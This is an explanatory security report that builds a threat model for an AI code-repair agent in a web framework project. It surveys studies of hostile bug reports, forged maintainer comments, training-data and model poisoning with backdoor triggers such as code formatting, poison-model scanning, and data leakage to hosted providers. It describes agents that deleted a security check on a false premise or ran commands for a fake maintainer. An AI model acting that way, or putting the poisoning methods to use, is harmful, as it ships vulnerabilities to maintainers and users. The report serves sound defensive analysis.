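| Chen and colleagues | The text of a report | The patches that earlier attempts produced | A bot or a careless reviewer merges what passes | A static analyser flags the new code and other code calls it |
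| Trad and colleagues | The text of a report | The public repository, nothing about the agent | The project accepts passing patches or sends them to review | The patch passes the tests and contains a payload that runs |
| Yan and colleagues | A small fraction of the training data | What kind of code to target | A developer uses the suggested code | The model writes the chosen insecure code |

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as each study defines that goal. The definitions differ, so the rates measure different things. Przymus and colleagues in effect estimate *Pr[Payload = 1]*. Of their 38 reports meant to plant a vulnerability, 33 succeeded by their count. But 11 of the 38 patches failed the tests, and the published totals don't show how many of those 11 were among the 33. Between 22 and 27 reports therefore succeeded and produced a patch that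 passed the tests. Counting only these lowers the rate from 87% to between 58% and 71%.

Chen and colleagues' best-known figure is 0.91, the share of correct patches that were also vulnerable (*Pr[Payload = 1 given T = 1]*). It comes from an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash that produced a correct patch on only 11% of tasks, so about 10% of attempts ended in a patch that was both correct and vulnerable. The 0.91 would matter to a maintainer who already has a passing patch from a hostile report, but the 10% is the relevant figure for estimating how many hostile reports will lead to a correct but vulnerable patch.

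### Who wrote the report

Przymus and colleagues play down both spoofing and repudiation, but their paper gives reasons to keep both in the threat model. They suggest letting the agent work only on reports from trusted contributors, which fails if an attacker can pose as one using a bought identity. They also recommend recording each patch's origin and check results, which is the usual protection against repudiation.

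Checking an account's age would not help much. The author's account still existed for 35 of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found. Half of those accounts were at least 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old.

An attacker may not need a convincing account. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, exploited the way agents receive comments, as structured text with the author's name in one field and the comment in another. A language model interprets this structure loosely, where a conventional program would apply strict rules, so it can process part of a comment that imitates the structure as a second comment by someone else. In their demonstrations, an ordinary commenter passed as a maintainer and got three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to run commands.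 The attacker has to know the data format, which Choi and colleagues consider realistic. In Tidegate's tracker, the maintainer would still see the true author while the agent acted on the false one.

Przymus and colleagues did not use any attack type that relied on posing as a maintainer. Their success rate therefore excludes any increase from a forged identity, and Tidegate should treat it as the rate for strangers who claim no authority.

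### What the attacker could see

Chen and colleagues let the attacker read each patch and revise the report, for up to ten rounds. That is realistic for Tidegate's first design, in which any report starts the agent and every branch is public. If the maintainer starts each repair by hand, the attacker would need to get ten reports past a person, so an attack success rate measured with ten rounds of feedback overestimates the risk. The attacker can still test reports on a private copy of the repository. Reports that Chen and colleagues tuned on one model often worked just as well on another.

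Chen and colleagues reported static success rates between 69% and 83% for SWExploit. When Trad and colleagues reran it against three other models, they found rates of only 18.8% to 26.4%. Part of the gap may come from losing the feedback, but the rerun doesn't prove this, because Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five attack types and judged success differently.

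SWEADV's attacker supposedly knows nothing about the agent, but Trad and colleagues gave it more help than that implies. They kept a report only if it had produced the intended payload in a trial run, which used the same agent software as the final test but a different model. They also chose the function each report should mention by consulting the developers' official fix, which an attacker writing about an unfixed bug would not have. The resulting success rate is for reports that had already worked once, so a stranger's first attempt would probably do worse.

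### What "vulnerable" means, and who merges

Chen and colleagues count a patch as vulnerable if a static analyser called Bandit flags it and other code calls the flagged function. They also tested whether the weaknesses could be exploited, by running the patched programs on inputs they had written by hand. With one agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% of patches were vulnerable and 13% were exploitable. Across all 12 combinations of agent and model, the exploitable share ranged from 13% to 54%. The exploitable shares are lower bounds, because nobody could try every input that might trigger a weakness.

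Relying on an analyser can also make an attack look less successful than it was. In SWEADV, Bandit flagged only 10.4% to 13.2% of the patches that passed the tests and contained a working payload. A study that counted only the patches Bandit flagged would have recorded most of those attacks as failures. None of the studies directly measured how many patches an outsider could exploit on a running server, which is the relevant number for Tidegate.

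A threat model that assumes automatic merging or a careless reviewer ignores the hostile patches that review would stop. If a maintainer would reject half of the hostile patches that pass the tests, the attacker's success rate is half the measured one. How many a reviewer would catch depends on the attack. An experienced developer and a security specialist who read Przymus and colleagues' reports found them plausible at first glance. On closer inspection, the requests to send secrets to an outside server were easy to recognise, while the requests to undo an old security fix were harder. A maintainer who reads quickly might therefore reject the first kind but merge the second.

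Rates from poisoning studies are also conditional. Yan and colleagues assume that the harmful examples are already in the training data. An attacker who plants examples must first get them collected, and the model's developer must then leave them in. The rate applies only after these steps, which are the hardest part of the attack. The publisher of a tampered model can skip them because they control the training. Yan and colleagues tested code completion, in which the model continues a developer's unfinished code, so their results don't show how often a poisoned model would write a bad patch as a repair agent.

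## Risks in the data: training sets, model supply and confidential reports

Tidegate has to track both the data used to train its repair model and the data the project sends to that model. The model learns to write patches from code that strangers published, so harmful or careless examples can enter it long before Tidegate uses it. A confidential report can also leave the project whenever the agent makes a request. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because the surest way to keep a report private is to run a downloaded model, which someone may have tampered with.

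### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning is an attack method, and a backdoor is one possible result. Yan and colleagues show the difference with Flask, a Python web framework. When a developer starts a function that displays a page, a clean model suggests Flask's display function, which guards against malicious text from users. An attacker can plant examples in the training data that pair ordinary code for such functions with a call that bypasses the guard. The trained model then suggests the unsafe call to everyone who writes such a function. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the examples, such as a particular comment, and the model suggests the unsafe call only when the trigger is present. In both cases, the unsafe line is valid code and looks normal.

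A backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, so it affects fewer victims than an attack without a trigger. But it passes tests on ordinary tasks, which may reveal an attack that needs no trigger.

The risk also depends on who trains the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains on the attacker's examples, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. In data poisoning, the victim holds the dataset and could find the bad examples. After model poisoning, the victim has only the weights, the numbers that training produced, and nobody can read a planted weakness directly from them.

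### Where harmful examples enter

The earliest entry point is pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text and code collected across the internet. An attacker only has to publish something that dataset builders will collect. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) describes an attacker who puts unsafe code in public repositories, inflates their popularity with fake accounts, and waits for a dataset builder who collects popular projects to include them.

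Attackers can also target fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. For vulnerability repair, the examples are often pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. Improta proposed training a model on such pairs in reverse, so that it turns safe code into unsafe code that does the same job. The attacker would run this "un-repair" model on less than 3% of another dataset and leave the English descriptions unchanged. In Improta's example, a C function that limits how much input it reads becomes one with no limit. The paper sets out a plan for testing the attack but reports no results, so it doesn't establish how often the attack would succeed. It did show early that attackers can also use datasets collected for repair.

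An attacker can also publish tampered weights instead of altering a dataset. Model-sharing sites hold many adapted copies of well-known models, and a volunteer project may choose one because it is smaller or better at code. A checksum, a short value computed from a file, can confirm that the download matches what the publisher uploaded, but it can't show how the publisher trained the model.

### How few documents are enough

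Researchers used to measure the attacker's contribution as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe from poisoning. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), a tenth of a percent is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model, regardless of how much data it was trained on. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

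They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed when they used only 100.

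The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was still vulnerable to 250 poisoned documents, which made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference. A project that fine-tunes its own repair model therefore can't rely on a larger dataset to dilute poisoned examples.

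Filtering helps, but it only multiplies the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If 250 documents need to survive and the filter removes 90% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 2,500.

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, a simple behaviour they chose because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. This does not show that 250 documents can make a model write vulnerable patches. Anthropic's own account of the study says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting a chosen document into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer.

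The study also left open whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this in a model that runs commands, which is much closer to a repair agent than a model that prints gibberish. The researchers poisoned the pre-training data, then trained the model on clean examples, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. They report that the backdoors survived. However, they followed an open research recipe, and a commercial developer's filters and training may differ.

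A dataset builder also cannot assume that fewer than 250 poisoned examples are harmless. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, show that an attack is more effective when the attacker carefully chooses which examples to poison. They score examples by comparing a model's output on an input containing the trigger with its output on the same input with the trigger neutralised, which isolates the trigger's effect. On three code tasks, their selection method beat others at very low poisoning rates, and its advantage grew as the rate fell. The chosen examples also worked against models other than the one used for scoring.

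### A trigger that the project supplies itself

A secret phrase is an awkward trigger for a code model because the attacker has to get it into someone else's prompt. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using code formatting as the trigger. Many projects run a formatter, a program that standardises spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. In the paper's review of the top 100 Python repositories on GitHub, which left out those without code or outside contributions, 68% enforced a style on pull requests. If Tidegate is written in Python and formats every file with Yapf, one of these formatters, then every file the agent reads contains the trigger, and the attacker never has to contact the project.

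In this model poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model twice. The first round uses real scripts in five styles to teach the model to tell the styles apart. The second teaches it to complete Yapf-formatted code with a vulnerable function and other code with a secure one. The attacker then publishes the result as a secure coding model. Tran and colleagues poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct this way, once for each type of weakness, and counted how often the static analyser CodeQL found that weakness in the completed code.

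| Weakness | Scripts generated for the study | Real scripts on related tasks | Real scripts chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from the top left of this table. For path traversal, the type of flaw in Tidegate's upload code, the rate falls to 64.8% on related real scripts and 29.8% on random ones. Random scripts probably give the model fewer natural places to put the weakness. Even so, the original model produced a path traversal flaw in only 0.3% of the random scripts. On related scripts without the trigger style, the poisoned model's rate was 5.4% and the original's was 5.2%, so a tester who used another formatter would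 have seen almost no sign of the poisoning.

The rates are of limited use to Tidegate because the study used CodeQL both to label the training examples and to judge the results. Every success in the table is therefore code that CodeQL can detect, and a project that ran the same queries on each patch would get a warning about all of them. An attacker who expected this could train the model on weaknesses that CodeQL misses. Tran and colleagues tested code completion rather than repair, so their rates don't measure how often a repair agent would write such a patch, or how often an outsider could exploit it.

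Benchmark scores might reveal the tampering. The paper's abstract gives the input-validation model's loss as under 5%, but in its results the score fell from 85.4 to 80.0 on one standard coding test and from 90.5 to 83.6 on another. The model poisoned for SQL injection fell to 73.8 on the first test. A careful user could notice the drop, but only if they knew which original model to compare the tampered one with.

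Cleaning a poisoned model is difficult. Instructions to write secure code had almost no effect on the attack. When Tran and colleagues retrained a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts, its path traversal rate with the trigger fell only from 85.8% to 81.9%.

### Scanning a model for planted weaknesses

If cleaning works poorly, a project can at least try to detect whether a model is poisoned before using it. Yan and colleagues built a scanner, CodeScan, that needs neither the training data nor the trigger. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to complete the planted code once it has written the first token, even without the trigger.

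To use CodeScan, the user names a vulnerability type and supplies harmless, unfinished code snippets that should lead to a secure completion. Yan and colleagues used 20 snippets for each type. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20, lets the model continue, and repeats this for each token in a vocabulary. For each token, it compares the 20 continuations line by line, ignoring details such as variable names, and groups those with the same structure.

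If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, CodeScan treats it as a pattern. Otherwise, it measures how evenly the continuations are spread. With *K* groups, and *pᵢ* as the share of continuations in group *i*, the entropy is

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*.

Entropy (*H*) is highest, at *log₂ K*, when all *K* groups are the same size. If *H* is above 85% of that maximum, the continuations have diverged, and CodeScan keeps only the lines that matched up to that point. For example, five groups of four would reach the maximum and end the comparison, whereas one group of 14 and three small groups would count as a pattern.

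Harmless code can also contain recurring patterns, such as a list of the months of the year. CodeScan therefore passes each recurring pattern to another language model, GPT-5 mini, and reports the scanned model as poisoned only if the pattern contains the named vulnerability.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, using four published attacks and three types of vulnerability. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, CodeScan found every poisoned one. It also wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of clean models. An earlier scanner, which looks for repeated tokens rather than repeated structure, had a false alarm rate of 70.37%. A CodeScan run took just under an hour on average.

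A false alarm rate of 7.41% is a problem if poisoned models are rare. If one downloadable model in 1,000 is poisoned, scanning all 1,000 would produce one correct alarm and about 74 false ones. When CodeScan raises an alarm, someone should therefore read the suspicious code it recovered, which is short enough to check by hand. The 7.41% rate is a rough estimate because the study had only 27 clean models.

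An attacker who knew about CodeScan might plant fewer examples, hoping to stay below its threshold. Yan and colleagues found no poisoning rate at which the attack worked well and CodeScan missed it. However, they gave CodeScan the correct first token in this test, so it did not have to search. In another test, they planted three versions of the same weakness in one model, and CodeScan missed one that rarely worked for the attacker.

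A clean scan covers only the vulnerabilities that the user named. The style attack may also be harder to find than the four attacks that Yan and colleagues tested. Each of those four makes a model repeat a particular piece of unsafe code. Tran and colleagues trained on thousands of different vulnerable functions, so there may be no single pattern to recover.

### How honest data teaches incomplete repairs

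A model can learn bad repairs even from a dataset that no attacker has tampered with. People who build datasets of security fixes typically look for code changes linked to a known vulnerability, then label the old code vulnerable and the new code fixed. Either label can be wrong. For example, if a change touches six functions and only one had the flaw, the other five enter the dataset as examples of vulnerable code.

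The "fixed" label is the greater danger for repair. The incomplete 2016 plexus-utils patch would have entered such a dataset as a correct repair. A model trained on it learns to compare the characters of two paths when it should compare folders. Qi and colleagues' count of incomplete fixes suggests the problem is not rare, though the count covers only vulnerabilities with more than one patch.

Unrelated edits cause a different error. Developers often rename a variable, update a version number or tidy nearby code in the same change as a security fix. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model sees the vulnerable code *v* and learns to predict the recorded fix *f* token by token, by minimising

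*L = −Σₜ log P(fₜ | v, f₁, …, fₜ₋₁)*.

This formula doesn't distinguish the tokens that fixed the vulnerability from the other changed tokens. Suppose a change to Tidegate adds a two-line path check and renames a variable on 18 other lines. If the lines are similar in length, about 90% of the changed tokens that the model learns to predict belong to the renaming. The model may learn to include a lot of tidying in security fixes, or it may imitate the tidying and leave out the check.

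Automatic labelling reduces the work but adds its own errors. If an analyser is used to label code as secure, any code whose weaknesses it misses becomes an example of good practice. Bandit missed most of the working payloads in Trad and colleagues' tests, so labelling a dataset with Bandit alone would have marked those patches as secure.

Attackers face the same problem with data quality. Tran and colleagues found that fine-tuning on public vulnerable code did not produce an effective attack, because the code was poor and too varied. They generated 119,125 scripts of their own and had the model retry those that failed automatic checks. Builders of honest repair datasets could run similar checks, and could also test a known exploit against the old and new code in each pair. This would remove pairs in which the old code was never vulnerable or the new code still is. It would not have caught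 the plexus-utils patch in 2016, because nobody had published the second exploit. Many old fixes also have no working exploit to run.

An incomplete fix in a dataset could also be deliberate. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all published poisoning attacks insert or replace text, and that few researchers have studied deletion. In a repair dataset, an attacker could take a complete fix from a real project and delete the part that blocks a second route to the vulnerability. The result would look just like a developer's oversight, so checking the fix is more useful than judging the contributor's intent.

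### What a hosted model receives

Once training is over, the main risk is data leaving the project. To repair Tidegate's upload flaw, the agent sends a hosted model the vulnerability report, the relevant source files, any crash output, and the results of each command. The model returns a draft patch, and the agent usually includes it in the next request. By the end of a run, the provider has received almost everything an attacker would need.

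Tidegate's source code is already public, so a copy of it on a provider's server reveals nothing new. The link between a particular function and an undisclosed flaw must stay secret. A company with private code has to protect the code as well. A PoC taken from a user's real upload may contain that person's files, and crash output can include server names and folder paths.

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from the security firm Mandiant, advises organisations to agree zero data retention with their model provider. This is meant to guarantee that the provider never trains on their code or on the vulnerabilities they discover. A contract should cover both retention and training, because a provider could store requests for a month without training on them, or promise not to train on them without mentioning storage.

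For an undisclosed vulnerability, storage is usually a more urgent risk than training. A stored request is dangerous immediately, while a new model may take months to train and release, by which time the flaw may be public anyway. If a provider kept requests for 30 days, a report sent on the first day of a 90-day secrecy period would remain on its servers for a third of that period. With a 30-day secrecy period, it would remain there until publication.

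Even a strict retention term applies only to what the provider keeps after processing the report. An insider or intruder might still read the report while the provider's systems process it. The term may also have exceptions for abuse investigations or legal orders, so the maintainer has to read it before sending anything. The term doesn't cover the project's own session logs, or a search engine that the agent queries with the name of the vulnerable function. Tidegate can't check whether the provider has deleted anything. If the provider breaks its promise, Tidegate can complain under the contract, but the flaw is no longer secret.

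Sending less data is a more dependable protection, because nobody can leak a file they never received. Czarniak recommends removing sensitive data before the prompt reaches the model and using synthetic data for tests. Tidegate can replace a user's archive with an invented one with the same dangerous entry name, but it can't remove the description of the flaw, which the model needs to write the repair.

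Only a local model avoids sending the description, at the cost of weaker repairs and exposure to tampered weights.

### A public fix gives the flaw away

Even if Tidegate keeps the report secret, it eventually has to publish the fix, and an attacker can then learn from the new path check which archives used to get through. The regression test, which confirms that the flaw stays closed, may even contain a working exploit.

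Users are at risk from the moment an attacker can build an exploit until they install the update. If the fix becomes public on day *c*, an attacker needs *a* days to build an exploit, and a user updates on day *u*, that user is exposed for

*max(0, u − c − a)* days.

Suppose the agent pushes the fix to a public branch on Monday, the maintainer releases it on Friday, and a user updates ten days after that. The fix has then been public for 14 days, so if the attacker needs one day, the user is exposed for 13. Publishing the code and the release together would cut this to nine days. Tidegate controls the gap between the code and the release, but it has little influence over when users update.

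The value of *a* is the least certain part. Lbath and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview needed only hours, but a restricted model's ability in a test doesn't show how quickly real attackers act. Tidegate should assume that attackers need only hours, since this does little harm if most turn out to be slower.

Czarniak cites another widely quoted figure, a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report. It means that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch existed. It doesn't show how long users have once a fix is public, because attackers who exploit a flaw before its patch exists can't have learned of it from the patch. A mean can also combine very different cases. If attackers exploited one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 9 and 10 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven, even though two of the three attacks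 came after the patch. The figure still gives Tidegate a reason to repair quickly, since an attacker may already know about the flaw.

### Tidegate's data threats

Tidegate's maintainer decides to use a hosted model for public bugs and a downloaded one for private reports. This limits what the provider learns, but the project then has to check the downloaded model itself. The table gives one control for each threat and what that control would miss.

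| Threat | Control | Limit of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public code has taught the hosted model to write unsafe patches | Replay known exploits and run static analysis on every patch, whichever model wrote it | A new weakness passes if no test reaches it and no analyser recognises it |
| The downloaded model contains a planted weakness | Download from the original developer, record the checksum, and scan for the flaws that matter most to a web framework | The checksum says nothing about training, and the scan covers only the named flaws |
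| Tidegate's formatting style triggers a backdoor | Give the model the same repair tasks in several styles and compare the flaws in its patches | This finds only style triggers, and a small test may miss one that works occasionally |
| The project fine-tunes its own model on incomplete or mislabelled fixes | Run an exploit against both sides of each pair and remove unrelated edits | Many fixes have no published exploit, and a fix may leave an unknown route open |
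| The maintainer sends a private report to the hosted model by mistake | Have the intake script route everything from the private channel to the local model | A finder may post a serious flaw on the public tracker, or the maintainer may paste private details into a public task |
| A PoC contains a user's files | Build a synthetic archive that causes the same fault | The fault may depend on a detail that the synthetic archive lacks |
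| The public fix reveals the flaw before users update | Prepare the fix privately, publish it together with the release, and hold back the exploit test for a few weeks | The code change still reveals the flaw, and the public test suite can't detect its return in the meantime |

The first control matters even if Tidegate carries out all the others, because the project can't inspect a hosted model's training data or prove that a downloaded model is clean. For private reports, the maintainer has to run these checks by hand or on the separate test machine.

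## Attacks through bug reports and repository text

A repair agent has to act on text written by strangers, even if its training data is clean, its weights are untampered and its provider keeps its promises. A bug report is data, because it describes a fault, but it is also a request that the agent is meant to carry out. The agent therefore could not repair anything if it strictly followed the usual advice against prompt injection, which is to treat outside text as information and never as orders.

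Most bug reports state what the program does and what it should do instead. The agent can check the first claim by running the code, but it often can't check the second, because only the maintainer knows the intended behaviour or because it appears in a discussion from years ago. Suppose Tidegate has released its path check, and a stranger complains that uploads from a backup tool now fail. The agent builds an archive with an entry that points outside the upload folder, and Tidegate rejects it, just as the stranger described. This test makes the complaint look more credible, even though the rejection is the security fix working as intended.

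An attacker can write such a report without hidden text, malicious code or a command to ignore earlier instructions. An honest user with an unusual backup tool might write the same thing.

### False accounts and injected instructions

A false account misdescribes the software or what it should do, so the agent continues with the maintainer's task but on a wrong premise. An injected instruction gives the agent a different task, such as running a command. The instruction can be in a code comment, documentation or a tool's output, such as the message a third-party package prints when a test fails.

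Instructions to the model and false accounts of a fault need different defences. An instruction addressed to an AI model is out of place in a code comment, so a filter can look for it. Attackers also often hide such instructions from human readers. Nakibly and Babo found that removing hidden comments before the agent read the text would have stopped all 43 of the attacks they found on GitHub, though it would also have deleted legitimate hidden instructions. Removing hidden comments would not stop a false account, which is in plain view where people are expected to describe faults.

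Some bug reports combine a real fault with a harmful request. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) added bad coding advice to real bug reports. They point out that an honest user could paste the same advice from a contaminated tutorial. The agent would receive identical text either way, so the text alone can't show whether the reporter is hostile. Tidegate's intake check should therefore focus on what a report would change in the code.

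### How a system can undo its own security fix

Przymus and colleagues illustrate a false account with Django, a Python web framework. Django's developers had added a check to the function that removes HTML tags from text, to stop attackers from slowing it down with long runs of unclosed tags. The researchers had a language model write a report that presented this check as a bug affecting legitimate pages and requested the old behaviour. The report named the vulnerability that the check had fixed.

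The first stage used Llama Guard 4, a model that screens for harmful requests. It classified the report as harmless, since a request to delete a few lines of text-processing code doesn't look harmful. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked whether the report was suitable for automated repair and accepted it. The report identified the file, the recent change and the desired result, as a good bug report does.

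The repair agent, SWE-agent, then accepted the complaint as accurate and deleted the check, but the complaint was wrong. The check raises an error only when a stretch of more than 1,000 characters contains no closing bracket and at least 50 opening brackets. An ordinary page with one very long tag would not trigger it, so the agent could have disproved the complaint by running the check on such a page.

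GitHub Copilot reviewed the pull request and described the deleted search pattern as no longer used, which was true only because the same patch had deleted the loop that used it. Copilot also hid three comments it had rated low-confidence. CodeQL, the static analyser, raised no alert, probably because its rules look for dangerous code and this patch only removed code. No stage checked the patch against the original reason for adding the deleted lines, even though that reason was recorded in the project's history.

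A project's own tests have a better chance of catching a reversal. Of the 14 reversals the researchers attempted, seven failed the tests, three caused more failures but stayed within the number the project tolerates, and four caused no new failures. A regression test for the original vulnerability should catch a simple reversal, but Tidegate plans to withhold that test from the public suite for a few weeks after each security release. During those weeks the maintainer has to run it privately on every patch, because the published fix shows strangers which lines to file bug reports about.

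### Results by type of report

The Django report was one of 51 that Przymus and colleagues generated for copies of the Python projects Django, Flask, pip, requests and scikit-learn. SWE-agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced a patch for every report. Two security experts then judged whether each patch gave the attacker the intended result.

| What the attacker wanted | Attacker got the result | Patch failed the tests |
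|---|---|---|
| A task unrelated to the project | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| A pointless change that looks like maintenance | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| Test code that could leak secrets or contact an outside server | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| A chosen weakness in the project's code | 10 of 14 | 4 |
| The reversal of an earlier security fix | 13 of 14 | 7 |
| Total | 46 of 51 | 12 |

The overall success rate of 90% combines very different harms. Thirteen of the 46 successes only wasted computing and reviewers' time, and an agent that answers every report with a patch will nearly always fail that kind of test. The ten patches with leaking test code could send secrets out, but this does not mean that any secret left a real system.

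The results for chosen weaknesses and reversals are more informative for Tidegate. They come from only 28 reports and one combination of agent and model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they show that the agent rarely questioned a request. It even undid recent changes when the report asking for this gave almost no reason.

### Three metrics for a hidden weakness

In a reversal, the requested repair is itself harmful, and a project's tests may catch it if they are good. The other three studies test less noticeable attacks that aim for a correct but vulnerable patch, so they have to count repairs and weaknesses separately.

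Suppose an attacker submits *N* reports. Let *F* be the number of resulting patches that pass the tests, *I* the number that contain the intended weakness in code that the program can reach, and *S* the number that do both. Trad and colleagues define three rates:

- *Fix rate = F / N*
- *Injection success rate = I / N*
- *Attack success rate = S / N*

Chen and colleagues also report *S / F*, the share of correct patches that are vulnerable. If Tidegate received 100 hostile reports, 40 of the patches might pass the tests, 60 might contain the weakness, and 30 might do both. A researcher could accurately report these results as an attack success rate of 30%, an injection success rate of 60%, or a 75% share of correct patches with the weakness.

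The attack success rate can't be higher than the fix rate, so a low attack success rate may mean that the model resisted the attack, or only that it was poor at fixing bugs.

### Hiding a weakness in a genuine repair

All three studies used bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark that collects real bug reports from Python projects together with the developers' fixes and tests.

Chen and colleagues tested their attack, SWExploit, on 300 of these bugs. They used 12 combinations of three agents (SWE-agent, a simpler version called mini-SWE-agent, and ExpeRepair) and five models (Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Agents rely on error traces, stated requirements and reproduction scripts to decide where to change the code. SWExploit adds false evidence of this kind to a genuine report, so that the weakness appears to be a missing part of the program. It also analyses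 the program to find a place that the code already reaches, and revises the report in response to the agent's patch.

The researchers removed one component at a time from an attack on mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The complete attack made 77% of patches vulnerable. Without the revisions the rate was 53%, so an attacker who gets only one attempt is still a serious threat. The rate fell to 31% without the false evidence. Without the program analysis it fell to 1%, probably because nothing else in the program then called the vulnerable code.

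The rate also depends on which model writes the report. Against the same agent and model, it was 50% when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the reports and 91% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Better general-purpose models therefore help attackers even if the repair agent stays the same.

Peng and colleagues gave the attacker a single attempt. They tested 12 combinations, pairing SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, a general coding agent, with Qwen3-Coder, Kimi-K2-Instruct, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Each hostile report included a plausible purpose for the harmful advice, such as easier debugging. The advice worked best when it led the agent to write sensitive data into logs. With OpenHands and GPT-5 mini, 40.7% of these logging attacks succeeded. Agents often add logging as part of their normal work, so the request fits in. The agents were less likely to add code that runs text as a program, which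 models learn to avoid.

A model may write the same weakness without any attack, so results under attack should be compared with the rate without one. Peng and colleagues report that, with an attack, the rate of sensitive data in logs rose from 0.8% to 54.2% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and from 9.5% to 19.0% for Qwen3-Coder. The attack therefore accounts for nearly all of Kimi-K2-Instruct's rate under attack but only half of Qwen3-Coder's.

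In the study's summary figures, GPT-5 mini averages 13.7% across the three agents but has an overall rate of 62.9% with SWE-agent. With that rate, the average would be above 20% even if the other two rates were zero. The two figures must measure different things, so it is safer to quote the result for a single weakness and a single combination.

Peng and colleagues also forced Kimi-K2-Instruct to repeat the intermediate steps of a clean run, leaving it free to write only the final patch. The attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time. They attribute this to traces of the advice in the model's stored working state. A simpler description is that the advice was still in the model's input when it wrote the patch. Either way, a monitor that checked only the files the agent opened and the commands it ran would have detected nothing unusual.

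Trad and colleagues built SWEADV, a set of 750 hostile bug reports, by writing five reports for each of 150 bugs, one for each type of weakness. They tested mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, giving each model the same text. The attack success rate averaged 51.7%.

The rate was higher for weaknesses that fitted more naturally into a repair. MiniMax-M2.5 produced a passing patch with weak hashing (protecting data with an outdated algorithm) in 64.0% of cases. For path traversal, Tidegate's type of flaw, the rate was 44.7%, and with DeepSeek-R it was 40.0%. Trad and colleagues suggest that changes to file handling are more likely to conflict with the tests.

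The hostile reports barely reduced the agents' ability to fix the real bugs. With MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, the fix rate fell by about three percentage points. With GPT-5-Mini it rose from 55.3% to 63.5%, possibly because the attacker's detailed requirements also helped the model fix the real bugs. Tidegate's maintainer therefore can't assume that a manipulated patch will fix the bug poorly.

### Why the studies cannot be ranked

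The headline results might suggest that one attack is more than twice as strong as another, but each percentage covers something different.

| Study | Agents and models | Headline result | What the percentage covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | 1 agent, 1 model | 90% | All 51 reports, whether or not the patch passed the tests |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 agents, 5 models | Up to 91% | Only the correct patches, in the combination with the highest share |
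| Peng and colleagues | 3 agents, 4 models | 40.7% | One weakness in one combination, where the patch also had to pass the tests |
| Trad and colleagues | 1 agent, 3 models | 51.7% | All 750 reports, averaged over the models, where the patch also had to pass the tests |

Some of the results can be converted to approximate values of *S / N*. For Chen and colleagues' results, multiplying the rate of correct patches by the share of those patches that were vulnerable gives about 8% to 39% across the 12 combinations, compared with the headline figure of 91%. The combination with the 91% figure is near the bottom of this range because it fixed so few bugs, and SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 is at the top.

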